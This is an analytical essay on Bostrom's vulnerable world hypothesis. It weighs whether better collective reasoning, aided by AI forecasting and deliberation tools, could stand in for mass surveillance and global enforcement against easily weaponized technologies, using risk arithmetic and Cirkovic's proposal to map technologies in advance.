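# Whether better collective reasoning is enough to protect against easily weaponized technologies

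## The question and the vulnerable world hypothesis

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world order changes greatly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced it in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) with a thought experiment called "easy nukes", in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. He concluded that only very intrusive surveillance and strong global governance could protect civilization in general against inventions of that kind. Could a society that reasons better together, perhaps with help from AI, do without those measures? If not, could it get by with milder ones, or at least make the intrusive ones legitimate and temporary?

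### Easy nukes

In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Lord Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Physicists later worked out that a bomb takes kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and that making either one is slow, hard and costly. When Bostrom wrote "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", only nine states had nuclear weapons, and as far as anyone knew, no terrorist group had ever had one. Nobody in 1933 could have known that nuclear weapons would be so hard to make.

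Suppose a nuclear weapon could be made from glass, metal and a battery. Szilard wants to keep the discovery secret, but to persuade other physicists to stop publishing he has to tell them why, which spreads the secret. If he keeps quiet, one of them will discover it anyway. Even if he and Einstein get President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside guarded government laboratories, the government can't explain the ban without revealing the secret, so the expelled students try to guess the reason, and some of them guess right. Somebody boasts, a disgruntled employee talks, or a physicist abroad works it out independently.

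After nuclear weapons destroy a few cities, governments become willing to do more, but they can't remove the materials for the bombs, because civilization depends on metal and broken glass is everywhere. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, people abandon the cities and live without glass or electricity, with informants and police raids enforcing the bans, and the authorities may shoot anyone who holds banned materials. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with homemade nuclear weapons until nobody left can build another.

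Bostrom calls Szilard's problem an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. This makes it harder to rely on public deliberation, which normally involves sharing information.

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of gray. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People can draw balls but can't put them back, and he thinks nobody has yet drawn a black one more because of luck than care or wisdom. He admits that in a plain urn nobody could choose to leave the bad balls alone, because nobody can tell a ball's colour before drawing it. To allow for foresight, he adds textures that hint at a ball's colour and strings that tie some balls to others. The amount of texture represents how well researchers can recognise a dangerous line of work before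 they finish it, which matters a great deal to anyone who wants to rely on foresight instead of policing.

### The hypothesis and its terms

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, civilization will at some point gain capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless it "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition".

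Bostrom calls today's world order the semi-anarchic default condition and gives it three features. First, states have limited capacity for preventive policing. They can't watch people closely enough to reliably stop an individual or small group from breaking the law, even where more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes the act. Second, the capacity for global governance is limited, and no mechanism reliably solves coordination problems between states when they think their vital security is at stake. Third, people have the usual wide range of human motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would act to destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

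"Devastation" here means any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts over a decade. With about eight billion people alive, 15 per cent is some 1.2 billion deaths. As a share of population, that is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the Spanish flu. The Great Depression cut world GDP by an estimated 15 per cent or less, and most of the loss was recovered within a few years.

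Bostrom deliberately sets this threshold well short of extinction. He wants to know when staying in the present condition would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to surveillance and world government, and he expects that even people who are highly suspicious of both would accept them long before extinction was at stake.

The hypothesis does not imply that civilization is doomed, since its "unless" clause leaves a way out. Vulnerabilities can also close. In the easy nukes world, the danger ends if somebody invents an affordable way to stop the explosions from doing unacceptable damage. If no such protection is possible, the world stays vulnerable, and emergency measures may have to be permanent.

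### Weapons that small groups could use

An easily weaponized technology is what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that, in today's world order, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. He illustrates the tradeoff between ease and destructiveness with two scenarios that would each take five semi-skilled people a year.

In "moderately easy nukes" the team gets one bulky device of a few kilotons. Terrorism becomes a much worse problem, but the great majority of cities might well survive, and Bostrom thinks this may not quite amount to a civilizational vulnerability. In "moderately easy bio-doom" the team gets a biological agent that kills billions in a single release. One successful team anywhere is enough to cause those deaths, and he expects that civilization would probably fall within a few years. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese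 cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, and Al-Qaeda both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons.

The kitchen-sink bomb qualifies by the other route. One person could hardly carry hundreds of bombs to hundreds of cities without getting caught, but hundreds of people could each destroy one city without ever meeting. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is beyond deterrence, which would be more than eight thousand people in a world of eight billion. Whether such an easily made weapon is possible is a separate, empirical question.

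### The other types

Bostrom names three more types of vulnerability. In Type-2a ("safe first strike"), powerful actors, usually states, can devastate civilization and have an incentive to do so. In Type-2b ("worse global warming"), a great many people each have an incentive to do something slightly damaging, and the damage adds up to devastation. In Type-0 ("surprising strangelets", named for an imagined physics experiment that converts the Earth into exotic matter), a technology with a hidden risk destroys civilization by accident.

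Better reasoning helps most obviously with accidents. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the American bomb project, wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Los Alamos laboratory, ordered calculations, which indicated that it would not, and the first test in 1945 confirmed them. In 1954 the designers of Castle Bravo, a thermonuclear test in the Pacific, expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that one isotope of lithium would stay inert. In *Which Future?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2026) is glad that "it was the lithium-7 reaction they got wrong". A scientific community that checks its calculations more carefully and listens to people who doubt them directly lowers this kind of risk, provided less careful people don't rush into the same work.

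In the "safe first strike" scenario, the reasoning that matters happens inside a handful of governments. A change of attitude in even a few of them could help a lot, and Bostrom remarks that the scenario would be far less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. In the "worse global warming" scenario, everybody might understand the problem perfectly and carry on regardless, so reasoning has to lead to binding rules. Bostrom guesses that a private gain of less than 1 per cent of annual income could tempt half of humanity into an act that ruins everyone.

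Type-1 vulnerabilities are the hard case because even if nearly everyone on Earth reasoned superbly, the remaining few would still have the weapon. Bostrom writes that one actor's decision to be more cautious would do "basically nothing", and that risk assessment could help "only if it led to some other countermeasure being implemented". Likewise, collective reasoning as a whole seems to protect people from an easily weaponized technology only through what they do as a result.

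### An open question

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. *How vulnerable is the world?*, a shorter version for general readers by Bostrom and van der Merwe, repeats the point. Asked how likely a black ball was in The Cognitive Revolution's *The Path to Utopia, with Nick Bostrom*, he gave no number. His best guess was that one would come out of "intermediate levels of AI", perhaps a tool for designing biological weapons. In February 2026 he told the Iraqi Kurdish outlet Gulan Media, in *Professor Nick Bostrom to Gulan*, that with AI and biotechnology the world was "still at least a little bit off" from such a stage.

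The worry behind the vulnerable world hypothesis predates the term. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Vulnerable world hypothesis* traces the worry to a speech Bertrand Russell gave in the House of Lords in 1945, after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, in which he asked whether a scientific society can survive or must destroy itself.

Evidence will not settle the question in the ordinary way, because the hypothesis concerns every technology that anyone might ever invent. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) gives an example of how a civilization could live in a vulnerable world without suspecting it. The example is a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and deserts of magnesium dust, each grain sealed in a thin inert coat. Fire is practically unknown there because carbon dioxide smothers it. Then somebody learns enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and an intense spark.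 The magnesium catches fire and burns hot enough to break the carbon dioxide down into more oxygen, and the fire spreads across the planet. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations, but the example shows how a danger could seem absurd until the chemistry is known, after which anybody could start the fire.

He also offers a rough converse, the Friendly World Hypothesis, that such capabilities are extremely unlikely ever to appear, even if the world order stays as it is. He treats the two as ends of a continuum, and by 2026 Nielsen thought it was better to ask "how vulnerable is the world?" than whether either hypothesis is true. He thinks the answer changes with technology and with the ideas and institutions that steer it.

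That framing is more useful here. If vulnerability comes in degrees, modest improvements in how people reason and govern can help, even if they never provide the general protection Bostrom seeks. They offer less reassurance about bio-doom, because a single failure is enough to cause catastrophe.

### Collective reasoning and what AI might add

Collective reasoning here means how well a society forecasts, weighs evidence, deliberates and makes decisions together. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes two senses of collective rationality. The first applies to groups that discuss a question, and the paper cites an experiment by the psychologists Moshman and Geil in which groups far outperformed individuals on a standard puzzle about testing a hypothesis. The second applies to whole institutions, so a state counts as rational if its actions and decisions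 serve the collective ends of its citizens. Protecting against easily weaponized technologies requires both, because a panel can reach the right conclusion about a dangerous experiment while the ministry that could stop it does nothing.

The fullest list of what AI might contribute comes from the research organisation Forethought. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) groups the possible tools into five clusters:

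- tools that help people to see which claims and sources deserve trust;
- personal assistants that help people make decisions they will later endorse;
- forecasting and scenario planning, including a service that would answer a query with a probability as good as a top human forecaster's;
- negotiation and facilitation, to find deals and points of agreement quickly;
- privacy-preserving checks, which would let a trusted intermediary verify that parties are keeping an agreement without exposing their secrets.

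Forecasting could affect whether anyone sees a black ball coming, and the privacy-preserving checks could affect whether monitoring has to be as intrusive as people fear.

In a chapter that *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises, Karacapilidis and colleagues develop a deliberation assistant that checks facts, condenses feedback, spots contradictions and helps citizens build arguments. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) suggests that AI agents could simulate the downstream effects of a regulation. Such simulations could help a government predict what a licensing rule for laboratories would do before imposing it.

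Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle for the simpler tools. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) estimates that checking a social media post and drafting a corrective note costs roughly one to ten cents, which is trivial for a post with thousands of readers. The harder question is whether people would adopt such notes and trust the good ones over the distorted ones. Forethought concedes that AI could also make the situation much worse.

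*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Riedl and De Cremer's warning that AI may erode people's skills, amplify bias and make their ideas more alike. It adds that densely connected groups agree faster but may suppress alternatives. That could be dangerous if the first person to notice a black ball is a lone specialist with an unpopular opinion.

### Four things it could do

Bostrom lists four ways to stabilize a vulnerable world: restrict technological development, change the mix of human motives, establish extremely effective preventive policing, and establish effective global governance. He sees limited promise in the first two, so he turns to policing and governance. Better reasoning is not on the list, so it would have to help by advancing one of the four or by producing defences that make a weapon less harmful.

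The expected harm from a Type-1 technology is roughly the number of people able to use it, times the share who would, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm done by each success. Each protective effort works by reducing one or more of these factors. If a billion people could build the kitchen-sink bomb and one in a million would, there would be a thousand attempts. Stopping 90% of them would still leave a hundred cities destroyed, and stopping 99.9% would leave one. With a bio-doom agent, a single success would be enough to cause a global catastrophe.

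A society could avoid inventing an easily weaponized technology, so that no one would be able to use it. To do this, it would have to foresee which technologies are dangerous. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, proposes a map of possible technologies, a sort of "tech tree", that would show dangerous ones in advance. Everyone capable of inventing the technology would also have to refrain from doing so, and a general halt to invention would, in Bostrom's view, itself be a catastrophe.

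A society could build defences so that fewer attacks succeed and each does less harm. Bostrom's principle of differential technological development recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, such as outbreak monitoring and better air filtration, so that protection arrives before the danger or soon after. Collective reasoning is well suited to deciding which technologies to slow and which to speed up. The principle fails where attack permanently has the advantage over defence.

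Better collective reasoning could reduce the number of willing attackers, by persuasion or by catching despair and fanaticism early. This might help against a weapon that takes hundreds of users to devastate civilization, but if a single user is enough, it has to reach practically everyone.

A society that reasons better could also agree on enforcement that people accept. This would settle what officials may watch, who checks them and when they have to stop, but unlike the other three options, it would not replace policing. The enforcement might be as narrow as background checks in certain laboratories or as wide as the monitoring of whole populations. Bostrom points out that his argument supports only the capacity to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly disapproves of. Almost nobody wants a city destroyed, so people can easily agree on what to prevent, but they disagree about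 how much monitoring to accept and who should do it.

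## The case that surveillance and global enforcement would be needed

Bostrom concludes that surveillance and global enforcement would be needed because he finds each milder measure too weak or too narrow. The strength of his argument therefore depends on his reasons for rejecting those measures, which make up most of what better collective reasoning could offer.

### Ruling out the milder measures

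Bostrom rejects a general halt to technological development as both unrealistic and catastrophic. He counts ideas, ideologies and institutional designs as technology, so a halt would require people almost everywhere to stop inventing anything. He favours abandoning particularly dangerous lines of research, but that protects only against dangers that somebody has recognised in time.

Bostrom gives secrecy a little more credit but considers it a stopgap at best, since other people can rediscover whatever the censors suppress. Secrecy has a poor record in the cases he cites. American agencies tried to block the publication of strong encryption in the 1970s and 1980s and failed. Scientists' public argument over whether to publish certain bird flu results may have drawn more attention to the results than quiet publication would have. In the late 1970s the American magazine *The Progressive* published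 secrets about the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy. The article's writer, Howard Morland, wanted them published because he believed secrecy shielded the nuclear establishment from criticism. Bostrom admits that this record is skewed, because nobody would hear about a secret that scientists had kept successfully.

The Morland case points to a problem that Bostrom and two colleagues call the unilateralist's curse. When many people can each act alone and their judgments vary, someone is likely to act even if almost all of them think it unwise. Suppose a hundred scientists know a dangerous fact, and each has a 3 per cent chance of deciding that the public should know it. The chance that at least one publishes is 95 per cent. If better reasoning cut each scientist's chance of that mistake to 0.3 per cent, the chance of publication would fall to 26 per cent.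 But better reasoning would have to keep working as more people learned the fact.

Restricting materials works well when a weapon needs something rare, as nuclear weapons do, but fails when the ingredients are in every home or used in too many parts of the economy. Deterrence fails because some of the apocalyptic residual would go ahead even if certain the police would catch them.

The remaining measures, caution and risk assessment, are the closest to collective reasoning. Bostrom thinks appeals for caution achieve little when the risk-taker gets the profit or prestige and everyone shares the danger. Risk assessment helps only through the countermeasures it leads to, and it can even add to the risk, because a careful study of how a catastrophe might happen may be dangerous to publish.

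### The arithmetic of the residual

The remaining alternative is to change people's motives so that fewer want to cause mass destruction. Simple arithmetic shows why Bostrom expects little from this.

Bostrom's figure of one undeterrable person in a million gives 8,000 worldwide. Suppose that only one in a hundred of them, 80 people, has the means to use a weapon like the one in "moderately easy bio-doom", where one success is enough to cause catastrophe. If each of the 80 independently has only a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is 0.95 to the power of 80, or a little under 2 per cent. The chance of at least one success is therefore about 98 per cent.

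Even an extraordinarily successful programme of education, mental health care and persuasion that halved the number of attackers would reduce the chance of catastrophe only to 87 per cent.

| People willing and able to attack | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| 80 | 98% |
| 40 | 87% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 1 | 5% |

The figures of 80 attackers and a 5 per cent chance of success each are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. On average four attackers would succeed, and when one success is enough for disaster, halving that number reduces the risk only a little. To bring the risk down to 1 per cent with all 80 still trying, the police would have to stop 399 of every 400 attempts that would otherwise succeed. This is why Bostrom repeatedly asks for "extremely high" reliability.

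These odds cover a single round of attempts. The physician John Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, extended the reasoning over time, in order to explain why astronomers have found no sign of other civilizations. He needs only two quantities. E is the number of people or organisations able to end civilization, and P is the chance per year that any one of them does it, whether on purpose or by accident. The chance that civilization survives y years is then

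(1 − P)^(E × y)

and the time by which it has an even chance of having ended is roughly 0.7 / (E × P) years.

To gauge E, Sotos counted the author names on scientific articles indexed under "genetic techniques" from 2008 to 2015. He found more than 1.5 million, about 180,000 of them on five or more articles. He doesn't think that so many people could build a dangerous organism, but he thinks a few new techniques might give some of them the ability. With 10,000 able people and a yearly chance of one in ten million for each, the cumulative risk reaches 1 per cent in about ten years and 50 per cent in about 700. With a million able people and the same yearly chance, it would reach 50 per cent in about seven years.

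Sotos built on a 2013 model by Cooper that estimated the time to human extinction, defined as fewer than 4,000 people left alive. Cooper assumed that each of ten billion people had a one in ten million chance per year of releasing an agent that kills about half the population, and found that humanity lasted 8,000 years on average. This looks more reassuring than Sotos's result, but at those odds there would be about a thousand releases in the first year, so devastation in Bostrom's sense, the death of 15 per cent of humanity, would happen almost at once.

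All these calculations treat willingness and ability as unrelated, but they probably aren't. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that people with one have tended to lack the other. Somebody able to release a plague today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a stable personality and a promising career to lose. If so, far fewer than one in a hundred undeterrable people would have the means, and the figure of 80 is too high for the present. Exceptions include Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, a mathematician who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years, and Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the American anthrax attacks of 2001.

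Amodei worries that AI will break this link by giving a "disturbed loner" the skill of a virologist. He takes seriously the objection that such people may lack the patience for a project that takes months, or may not find disease an attractive weapon, and he would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes possible. Still, he calls this flimsy protection, because a rare motive "only has to materialize once". Sotos reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. Civilization's expected survival time is shorter if the yearly chance of using the technique varies from person to person than if everyone has the same average chance. In the extreme case, somebody learns the technique in order to use it, and the expected survival time drops to zero.

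*Who Should We Fear More*, a modelling paper on biological risk, helps to show when the residual starts to matter. It treats an attack as a chain of steps that must all succeed, and assumes that weak actors far outnumber powerful ones. When the chain is long, the most likely culprit is still a powerful actor. As the number of steps falls, weak actors can quickly become the more likely culprits. So Bostrom's argument applies to technologies that are already easy to use, and for harder ones a government is the more likely source of danger.

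### Why halving the attackers helps so little

Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 per cent. That is an even smaller effect than the fall from 98 to 87 per cent in the example above, which assumed that one successful attack is enough to devastate civilization. His estimate reflects a different uncertainty, since nobody knows in advance how destructive the next black ball will be, or whether it would take one attacker or a thousand to cause that devastation.

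He doesn't show the calculation, but a reconstruction that yields his figures is short. Assume that the number of attackers needed could lie anywhere within some range, with each order of magnitude equally likely, so that a number between 1 and 10 is as probable as one between 10 and 100. Statisticians call this a log-uniform distribution. Halving the residual then makes a difference only if the number needed lies between half the residual and the whole of it. If it is smaller, the remaining half can still devastate civilization, and if it is larger, even the full residual could not have done so. The band between a half and a whole covers 0.30 of an order of magnitude, since the base-10 logarithm of 2 is 0.30. If the whole range spans D orders of magnitude, the reduction in risk is

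0.30 / D

which is 10 per cent for D = 3 and 5 per cent for D = 6.

Bostrom's own example fits the upper figure. He supposes that an average individual might become able to kill a million people, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone, with each possibility about equally likely. Devastation means roughly 1.2 billion deaths, so the number of attackers needed ranges over about three orders of magnitude, from 1,200 if each kills a million people to one if a single attacker can kill everyone.

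The estimated cut of 0.30 / D is in percentage points, and it equals the proportional cut in risk only if the residual is large enough to cover the whole range, so that devastation was certain to begin with. If the range starts at one attacker and only 80 people are both willing and able, halving their number removes about 16 per cent of the risk. With ten such people, it removes 30 per cent. Reducing the number of attackers is thus worth more while few people can use the technology. Bostrom makes much the same point about the first years of a biological black ball, when perhaps only specialists in one type of laboratory could exploit it. Closer screening of applicants to those laboratories could then reduce the risk substantially and allow time for a more lasting solution.

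### The High-tech Panopticon

If a very easy method of mass destruction became public and its ingredients were widely available, Bostrom thinks the only remaining defense would be to intercept attempts to use it. To show how far this might go, he describes a system called the High-tech Panopticon. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with microphones and multidirectional cameras. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and audio, and AI classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" may question the wearer, ask for a better view or send a police unit or a drone. People may take off the tag only in places with adequate sensors, which include most buildings and vehicles.

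Bostrom chose the Orwellian names deliberately, as a reminder of the other ways people could use the system. His design also includes safeguards. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until investigators need them, and both AI and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse. In one variant, the system sends an anonymous clip to a hundred random citizens, and the authorities see the full feed only if at least ten of them find it worrying. Encryption would not protect plotters, because the cameras would record whatever they typed.

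Bostrom calculates that monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP if the cost fell to around $140 per person per year. For 8 billion people that comes to $1.12 trillion a year, so the claim holds as long as world GDP is above $112 trillion. He does not estimate what the system would have cost when he wrote. He adds that at $140 per person the system would plausibly pay for itself through ordinary law enforcement, because it would nearly eliminate many forms of crime and so reduce spending on police, courts and prisons.

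Prices have moved in that direction. According to a transcript from CEO Interviews, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimated in 2026 that having AI examine one frame every ten seconds from each of America's 100 million surveillance cameras would cost $30 billion a year, and he expected the price of a given level of AI capability to keep falling tenfold annually. That is $300 per camera, about twice Bostrom's figure, and one more year of the trend would bring it to $30. But this comparison understates the cost of the Panopticon, because a freedom tag has several cameras and records sound, one frame every ten seconds could easily miss what someone's hands are doing, and Patel's estimate excludes the devices, networks and officers.

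The software also has to interpret the footage. In *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) describes systems that can already answer questions about video in ordinary language. He argues that AI makes mass spying possible, just as computers and networks made mass surveillance possible. Before AI, governments could collect footage, but none could employ enough people to watch it all.

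It is much less clear whether the Panopticon would stop an attack. Bostrom says this depends on how long the weapon takes to prepare, how visible the preparation is, and whether it can be distinguished from innocent activity on camera. He finds it plausible that a state making full use of today's technology could handle "a considerable chunk" of Type-1 vulnerabilities, but he offers no test of this. A system that has to catch all but one in 400 plots would need to react to very faint signs. If it flagged one person in a thousand each day, officers would have to review eight million feeds daily, nearly all of innocent people.

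Bostrom also considers cruder policies that a frightened government might adopt without universal monitoring. It might imprison anyone who, according to some set of unreliable indicators, has a greater than 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city. He expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. At that ratio, holding all 8,000 members of the residual would mean jailing 800,000 innocent people. Milder versions would only bar such suspects from the necessary equipment, or require only people on a watch list to wear the tags.

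### Why one state could defeat it

Even a perfect Panopticon would cover only the countries that adopted it. Bostrom argues that if a weapon like the one in bio-doom existed, it would be unacceptable for even one state to leave its citizens unmonitored, unless it had another safeguard that worked almost perfectly. If a state refused for admirable reasons, such as a constitutional right to privacy, other countries would still have grounds to treat it as they treat a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists.

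If one person in a million is undeterrable, a country of 80 million has about 80 such people. Once the weapon is easy enough for all of them to attempt, the earlier calculation gives a 98 per cent chance of at least one success from that country alone. Attackers from elsewhere could also move there. Bostrom mentions that this problem already exists on a small scale with dangerous pathogens, where a lack of global coordination on rules lets bad actors look for the laxest country. The case for global enforcement is weaker for bombs that each destroy one city, because a single defecting country would endanger the rest of the world only to the extent that attackers could get bombs across its borders.

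Bostrom adds strong global governance to preventive policing. It would need only enough power to settle the most dangerous disputes between states and make reluctant governments comply. For the purposes of the vulnerable world hypothesis, it need not be legitimate, and he says that one dominant superpower would be enough if it could impose protective measures on everyone in an emergency. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists two ways in which very fast technological progress could bring about a global government. One country or coalition might become more powerful than the rest of the world combined, or the major powers might agree to stronger institutions to manage the pace of change. Collective reasoning would clearly play a part in reaching such an agreement. If one power became dominant instead, collective reasoning could matter only within that power, or earlier, in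 preventing its dominance.

Policing without global governance might even make things worse. Bostrom points out that the bloodiest wars between states have depended on modern governments' ability to tax, conscript and persuade their populations. Stronger control at home could lower the risk from individuals but raise the risk of a devastating war if states had no reliable way to settle their disputes.

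### The argument from timing

Bostrom argues that governments would probably be too late if they waited to build the system until they had identified a specific black ball, even though waiting would protect people's privacy until then.

Bostrom begins with nuclear weapons. Throughout the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that they could be destroyed at any time, even though getting rid of most of the warheads would have greatly reduced the danger and could have saved more than ten trillion dollars. Decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. Bostrom allows that a greater danger might have made states take the problem more seriously, but he calls this "rather shaky ground on which to rest the fate of civilization". His notes include a counterexample, the Montreal Protocol, under which states successfully dealt with ozone depletion.

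An international agreement takes time to explain, negotiate and set up, and one country may change its mind while another is still being persuaded. A surveillance system as elaborate as the Panopticon would take many years to build, not counting the time needed to win political support. But in a scenario Bostrom describes, a leading laboratory publishes a paper and, a week later, a blogger looking for readers explains how anybody could use the result to cause mass destruction. In a bad case the authorities might have hours or days to respond. The warning time could even be negative, if people deny the danger or if those who understand it can't explain it without spreading the recipe.

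His answer is to build the capacity in advance and leave it mostly unused. He acknowledges the danger of turnkey totalitarianism, in which a later government uses such a system for oppression. He suggests that structured transparency, which requires several independent parties to consent to the system's use, might reduce this danger. He also thinks a careful project begun in calm times could prevent a worse one begun in a panic.

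This argument is in tension with what Bostrom expects of politics. He thinks that the public would back extreme measures after several spectacular attacks, and that without them the will to act may never appear. But the timing argument requires the system to exist before the attacks. For bio-doom the first successful attack is the catastrophe, so there might never be a warning that people could survive and learn from. Society would then have to be persuaded to build the system in time by argument alone, about a weapon that nobody has yet made and whose details might be unsafe to discuss. So if Bostrom is right about timing, his solution depends on unusually good collective reasoning.

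### What Bostrom leaves open

He presents all this as a pro tanto reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning one that counts in their favour but that other considerations may outweigh. The more likely the vulnerable world hypothesis is, the stronger this reason becomes, roughly in proportion. He does not judge whether the measures would be desirable overall. He says almost nothing about their drawbacks, partly because he thinks people already know them well, and he warns readers not to infer that the objections are weak. He also accepts that either remedy could backfire. For instance, leaders with great powers of surveillance might take more foolish risks with accidents.

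He thinks it might be prudent to begin with partial measures in the fields where a black ball seems most likely, above all biotechnology, and he does not say that governments should start with the Panopticon. The partial measures include tracking key materials and equipment, monitoring scientists inside laboratories, checking the customers of biotechnology suppliers, and giving whistleblowers better protection. He expects them to protect against only some scenarios, and perhaps only temporarily.

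Amodei's remedies against AI-assisted attacks are similarly limited. He wants AI companies to block help with biological weapons, governments to require transparency first and pass narrower laws as the evidence gets stronger, and researchers to develop defences such as early detection and faster vaccines. Blocking works best while a few companies control the service that provides the dangerous skill, because they can refuse requests without anyone monitoring the whole population.

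Bostrom judges the milder measures mostly one at a time. This is the weakest part of his argument by elimination, because their effects multiply. In the example with 80 attackers, the risk depends on the number of willing people, the share of them with the means and the chance that each attempt succeeds. Halving all three would lower the risk from 98 to about 40 per cent. Cutting each tenfold would lower it to 0.4 per cent, without any single measure being close to perfect. That is below the 1 per cent that the police could reach only by stopping all but one in 400 plots. But a tenfold cut in the number of people who want to kill on that scale is far beyond anything Bostrom thinks possible, and where the ingredients are glass, metal and a battery, nobody can cut the share with the means. If the 0.4 per cent risk also recurred every year, the chance of catastrophe would pass one half after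 about 170 years.

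## The case for foresight and restraint

Most of the measures Bostrom considers apply only after someone has invented a dangerous technology. A society that saw the danger early enough could decline to invent the technology, or delay it until some protection existed. It would then have much less reason to monitor the public, because there would be nothing yet to misuse.

### Looking into the urn

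The astronomer Milan Ćirković argues for foresight and restraint in *Global Policy*, the journal that published Bostrom's article. He wants researchers to identify technologies that threaten civilization (Bostrom's "black balls") before anyone develops them, and to leave them undeveloped. He proposes a map of which technologies depend on which, so that analysts could mark the dangerous branches.

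Ćirković complains that Bostrom treats invention as an essentially random process, limited only by the laws of nature and by what people can already do. On his reading of Bostrom, weak policing, weak global governance and mixed human motives matter only after an invention has arrived. Ćirković would rather make invention itself less random. The complaint is a little unfair, because the balls that represent inventions in Bostrom's urn metaphor have textures and strings that can give researchers clues. Ćirković mentions this only in a footnote, as a "mild deviation". But Bostrom spends far more of his paper on policing and governance than on steering research.

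Bostrom writes that giving up technology in general looks "exceedingly unpromising". Ćirković replies that repairing his car looks just as unpromising to him when it breaks down, since it has tens of thousands of parts. He takes it to a mechanic instead of buying a new car or insisting that the manufacturer monitor every part from then on. The mechanic can't remember every part, but has a compact mental map of what the groups of parts do and which ones tend to fail.

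Ćirković thinks somebody could draw such a map for technology, because even a brilliant invention needs long testing and refinement, and engineers can explain each step in terms of neighbouring technologies. He points to exploratory engineering, the study of technologies that known physics would allow but nobody can yet build.

The analogy is imperfect because a mechanic has seen many similar cars break down, but nobody has watched a black ball destroy a civilization, and the technologies that matter most here are ones nobody has built. Still, some foresight is possible. In his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, H. G. Wells predicted nuclear warfare 19 years before Rutherford called nuclear energy moonshine, and Ćirković notes that the book inspired Szilard. But Wells couldn't tell whether such a weapon would be a black ball, because that depended on how hard it would be to make.

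Ćirković answers those who think the task is too complex with a list of confident mistakes, such as Auguste Comte's claim that nobody would ever learn the chemical composition of distant stars. He admits that this doesn't prove the problem solvable, but he puts the burden of proof on the sceptic. That seems too lenient a standard for the map, since a government would have to rely on it before relaxing any other protection.

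He doesn't ask for that much reliance, however. He presents mapping as an addition to Bostrom's policies and allows that it could count as part of the risk assessment Bostrom already recommends. He says that even a complete map would show only where it is relatively safe to go, and would not guarantee that anybody went there.

### Changing the order of arrival

One way to act on such a map is differential technological development, Bostrom's principle of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He illustrates it with laser isotope separation, a method of enriching uranium. Any technique that produces weapons-grade material with less energy or in a smaller plant weakens an important barrier to nuclear weapons, and he doubts that slightly cheaper nuclear power could make up for this. He would therefore discourage the research. Ideally, enrichment would become harder and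 more expensive, but he doubts that this can be achieved.

The principle can help even if people will eventually invent everything that can be invented, because the order of invention matters. Suppose a new weapon brings a 2 per cent chance of devastation every year until a defence exists. If the defence takes 20 years, the total risk is 33 per cent. If researchers have a head start and need only five years, the risk is 10 per cent.

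If no defence ever arrives, the same weapon carries an 87 per cent risk over a century. Bostrom admits that the principle offers no solution on its own where protection is much harder to develop than the weapon, or where destruction still has the advantage at technological maturity, when people have developed nearly everything they can. Delay would still help, because a later society might be better at handling black balls, and he adds that many people would prefer a catastrophe to come after they and their loved ones have died. Whether defences can keep up with a particular weapon is a technical matter, and foresight cannot create a defence that physics or biology rules out.

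### Tools for choosing soberly

Somebody has to judge which technologies to slow, and Forethought thinks AI could greatly improve such judgments. It argues that the quality of people's reasoning could determine whether they reach "a future that we've chosen soberly and wisely" or stumble into catastrophe. AI can think more cheaply and quickly than people, and it can spread knowledge beyond specialist communities. That could matter a great deal for black balls, because a danger may be obvious only to somebody who understands two distant fields.

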